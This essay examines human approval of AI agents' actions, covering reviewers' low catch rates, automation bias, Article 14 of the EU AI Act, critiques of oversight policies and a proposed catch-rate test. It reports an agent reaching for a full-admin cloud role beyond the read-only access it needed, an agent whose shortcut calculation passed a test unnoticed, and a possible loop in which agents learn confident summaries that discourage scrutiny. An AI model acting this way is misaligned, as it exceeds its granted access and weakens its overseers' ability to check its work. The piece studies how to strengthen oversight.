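A future European standard on human oversight may make testing more common. The draft in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, has clauses titled "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". Both start on the same page as the next topic, so the testing clause is probably short. Its title isn't enough to tell whether a company would have to measure a catch rate or reach a required one. DIN took public comments until 7 October 2026, and the text could still change.

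According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The provider may therefore be the one who does the testing, although the catch rate also depends on the staff, workload and habits of the company that uses the system.

### Four purposes of an approval step

Catching threats is only one reason to ask a person for approval. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an agent had to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode stopped it. If a permission prompt had appeared instead, it could have served four purposes.

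The first purpose is to catch the threat, which means the reviewer has to notice that the role would let its holder do almost anything. The detection experiments are directly relevant to this, and their results are mostly poor.

A prompt also lets users say what they want, so a low catch rate for dangerous commands is no reason to stop asking them. Only the user knows, for example, whether access had to be strictly read-only or whether a broader role would have been fine for an hour on a test account. Some of the approvals that Yan counted as misses may have reflected what participants wanted. Claude Code users often reject plans, which suggests that people use approval to express their wishes when the question is about the direction of the work.

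Third, an approval assigns responsibility. The log records who clicked "approve", but not whether that person understood the action or had a realistic chance of spotting the problem. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause. The experiments help in judging whether blame is fair, though they don't settle who should be liable. When 86% of testers approve a clearly dangerous command, a developer who does the same under similar conditions has acted as most people would, and punishing that developer is unlikely to make the next one more careful.

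Finally, a person can use the prompt to stop the agent. This can work even if the reviewer notices nothing, for example when a colleague calls to say that customers can't log in. The detection experiments provide little evidence about this. A test of stopping would measure how quickly people can halt the agent and what state it leaves the system in, since an agent halted halfway through moving a database may cause more trouble than one that finishes. If nobody else reports a problem, stopping also depends on detection because, as Passi and Singh point out, a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it.

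An approval step is much more reliable for recording a decision or pausing an agent than for catching threats. Article 14's requirements on overriding and stopping a system are mostly about giving people the means to act, but its requirement on detecting anomalies depends on what people notice.

### Can people do what the rules require?

#### Green on false reassurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people can't do what oversight policies ask of them. Requiring oversight can therefore legitimise a flawed system, because officials treat the overseer as a safeguard and feel free to use the system. Langer and colleagues cite Green when they argue that organisations should have to show by experiment that their oversight works.

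A weak reviewer is arguably better than none. Even Anthropic's testers stopped 143 dangerous commands. People's performance can also improve, since fuller prompts helped reviewers block more harmful requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

But this reply assumes that the system would be the same without the reviewer. If having a reviewer persuades a company to give an agent wider access, the agent may attempt more harmful actions. With catch rate H, the reviewer's benefit disappears once the number of threats grows by a factor of

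$$\frac{1}{1-H}$$

At a catch rate of 13.6%, that factor is 1.16, so a 16% increase in threats would cancel out the reviewer's benefit. At 60%, the factor is 2.5, so threats would have to increase by 150%. Green's worry is therefore most serious where reviewers catch the smallest share of threats. None of the detection experiments addressed how much access companies grant because a person is "in the loop".

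#### Mitchell and colleagues on lost skills

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators lose practice and lose track of what is happening, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer".

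Loss of skill is a different problem from approval fatigue, and breaks don't fix it. A well-rested developer who hasn't changed a database by hand for a year might read a command carefully and still not see what is wrong with it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents to win approval, and tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny, even if no one intends this.

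They consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.

There are good reasons to think that reviewing an agent's actions is hard, but they don't establish that people get worse at it over months. Much of the evidence cited for such a decline comes from self-reports or other kinds of work, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which might be a sign of adaptation. To measure lost skill, researchers would have to test the same reviewers repeatedly over a long period and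 compare them with people who still do the work by hand.

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are worth trying even if skills decline only slowly. Reviewers could regularly do the underlying task without AI, record their own view before seeing the agent's, and rotate between jobs. Companies could choose reviewers who don't benefit from approvals, and drop targets that reward output over scrutiny. They could also watch for reviews that get faster while approval rates stay the same. Faster reviews could mean greater skill, so Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors. If reviewers miss them, the company can order a break, a rotation or retraining.

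Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. It can also distort behaviour, since a reviewer judged on review time could leave each prompt open for longer. Users may also dislike the remedies, and the paper doesn't test whether any of them raises the catch rate.

#### Passi and Singh on ordinary failure

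Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society. It argues that agents will always need human oversight because failure is a normal part of how they work. An agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at each step. Better agents will fail less often, but they will still fail.

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. It used only one fly instead. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the test's tolerance and passed. The scientists found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps.

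Such a review can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two US presidential birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words.

Even if failure is inevitable, that doesn't mean a person must do the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Passi and Singh could cite the fly case in reply, since people who knew the laboratory's methods found an error that an automatic test had missed. That case supports having experts examine finished work when they have time. It is much weaker support for asking a busy user to approve each command, which Passi and Singh don't recommend relying on.

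They argue that intervention works only when users also know enough about the agent, can observe what it does and can control it. They recommend that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and that companies using agents give overseers time, training and the authority to halt a process or revoke the agent's credentials. These proposals are based on fieldwork and interviews, which show how oversight fails but don't measure how often.

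#### Anthropic on high-stakes changes

Anthropic has replaced routine approval with automated review for many users, but it still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. At companies such as Adobe and Nuro, engineers let agents run in auto mode, then review the finished code changes themselves. This way, people make fewer and larger decisions, but reviewing finished code won't reveal a password that leaked while the agent was working.

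Anthropic's own testers approved many dangerous commands, which may be a reason not to rely on people when the stakes are highest. Anthropic could reply that an engineer about to change a live system knows the change is risky, understands the system and will suffer the consequences, but its experiment didn't test people in that position.

The recommendation also leaves users to arrange the review. An explicit request can lift auto mode's block on production deployments, so someone who asks for a deployment may get no further prompt before it runs. A company that wants a person to approve every deployment should write an "ask" rule.

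### A requirement that someone could test

Suppose a rule required organisations to measure their reviewers' catch rate. One organisation plants 200 harmless test threats among its agents' requests, and its reviewers block 60. The catch rate is 30%. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating a 95% interval for a proportion, gives

$$\frac{0.30 + 0.0096 \pm 0.0642}{1.0192} \approx 24\% \text{ to } 37\%$$

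The interval assumes that the 200 results are independent. If 20 reviewers each saw ten test threats, and some reviewers were consistently more careful than others, the results provide less information than 200 independent ones would. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reviewer, the interval widens to about 22% to 39%. The organisation should report how many reviewers took part and how many different threats it used.

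A catch rate of 30% can also describe very different situations, as these invented results show.

| What to report | One possibility | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| False block rate | 1% (d′ of 1.8) | 30% (d′ of 0) |
| Position in the session | 30 of 100 caught early, 30 of 100 late | 45 of 100 caught early, 15 of 100 late |
| Threat rate | 200 threats in 20,000 requests (1%) | 200 threats in 400 requests (50%) |
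| Kind of threat | 18 of 60 deletions caught, 42 of 140 others | 50 of 60 deletions caught, 10 of 140 others |

Without the false block rate, an organisation could raise its score by telling staff to block more requests overall. To calculate that rate, someone has to check how many of the blocked requests were safe.

The organisation should choose at random when each test threat appears, so that early and late results are comparable. It should also keep test threats rare and report whether reviewers expected them, because reviewers would probably catch more threats than usual if 200 appeared in a single afternoon announced in advance.

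AESIA advises against planting errors in live use. This makes sense for insulin doses, because a doctor might give the wrong dose before anyone reveals the test. With an AI agent, software can block the planted command even if the reviewer approves it. That makes it safer to test reviewers during ordinary work, which is also more informative than a separate exercise where everyone expects errors.

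Reading 200 extra prompts would take less than two hours in total, at 33 seconds each, the median time for the ledger. Designing realistic threats and analysing the results would take more effort and could be hard for small businesses. Langer and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

A regulator could also set a pass mark. If the rule required the whole interval to lie above 50%, reviewers would have to catch at least 114 of the 200 threats, so this organisation, with 60 catches, would clearly fail. It could then redesign its prompts and repeat the test with 200 new threats. If the new threats were no easier to spot, a rise from 60 catches to 80 would be just large enough to count as a real improvement by the usual statistical standard.
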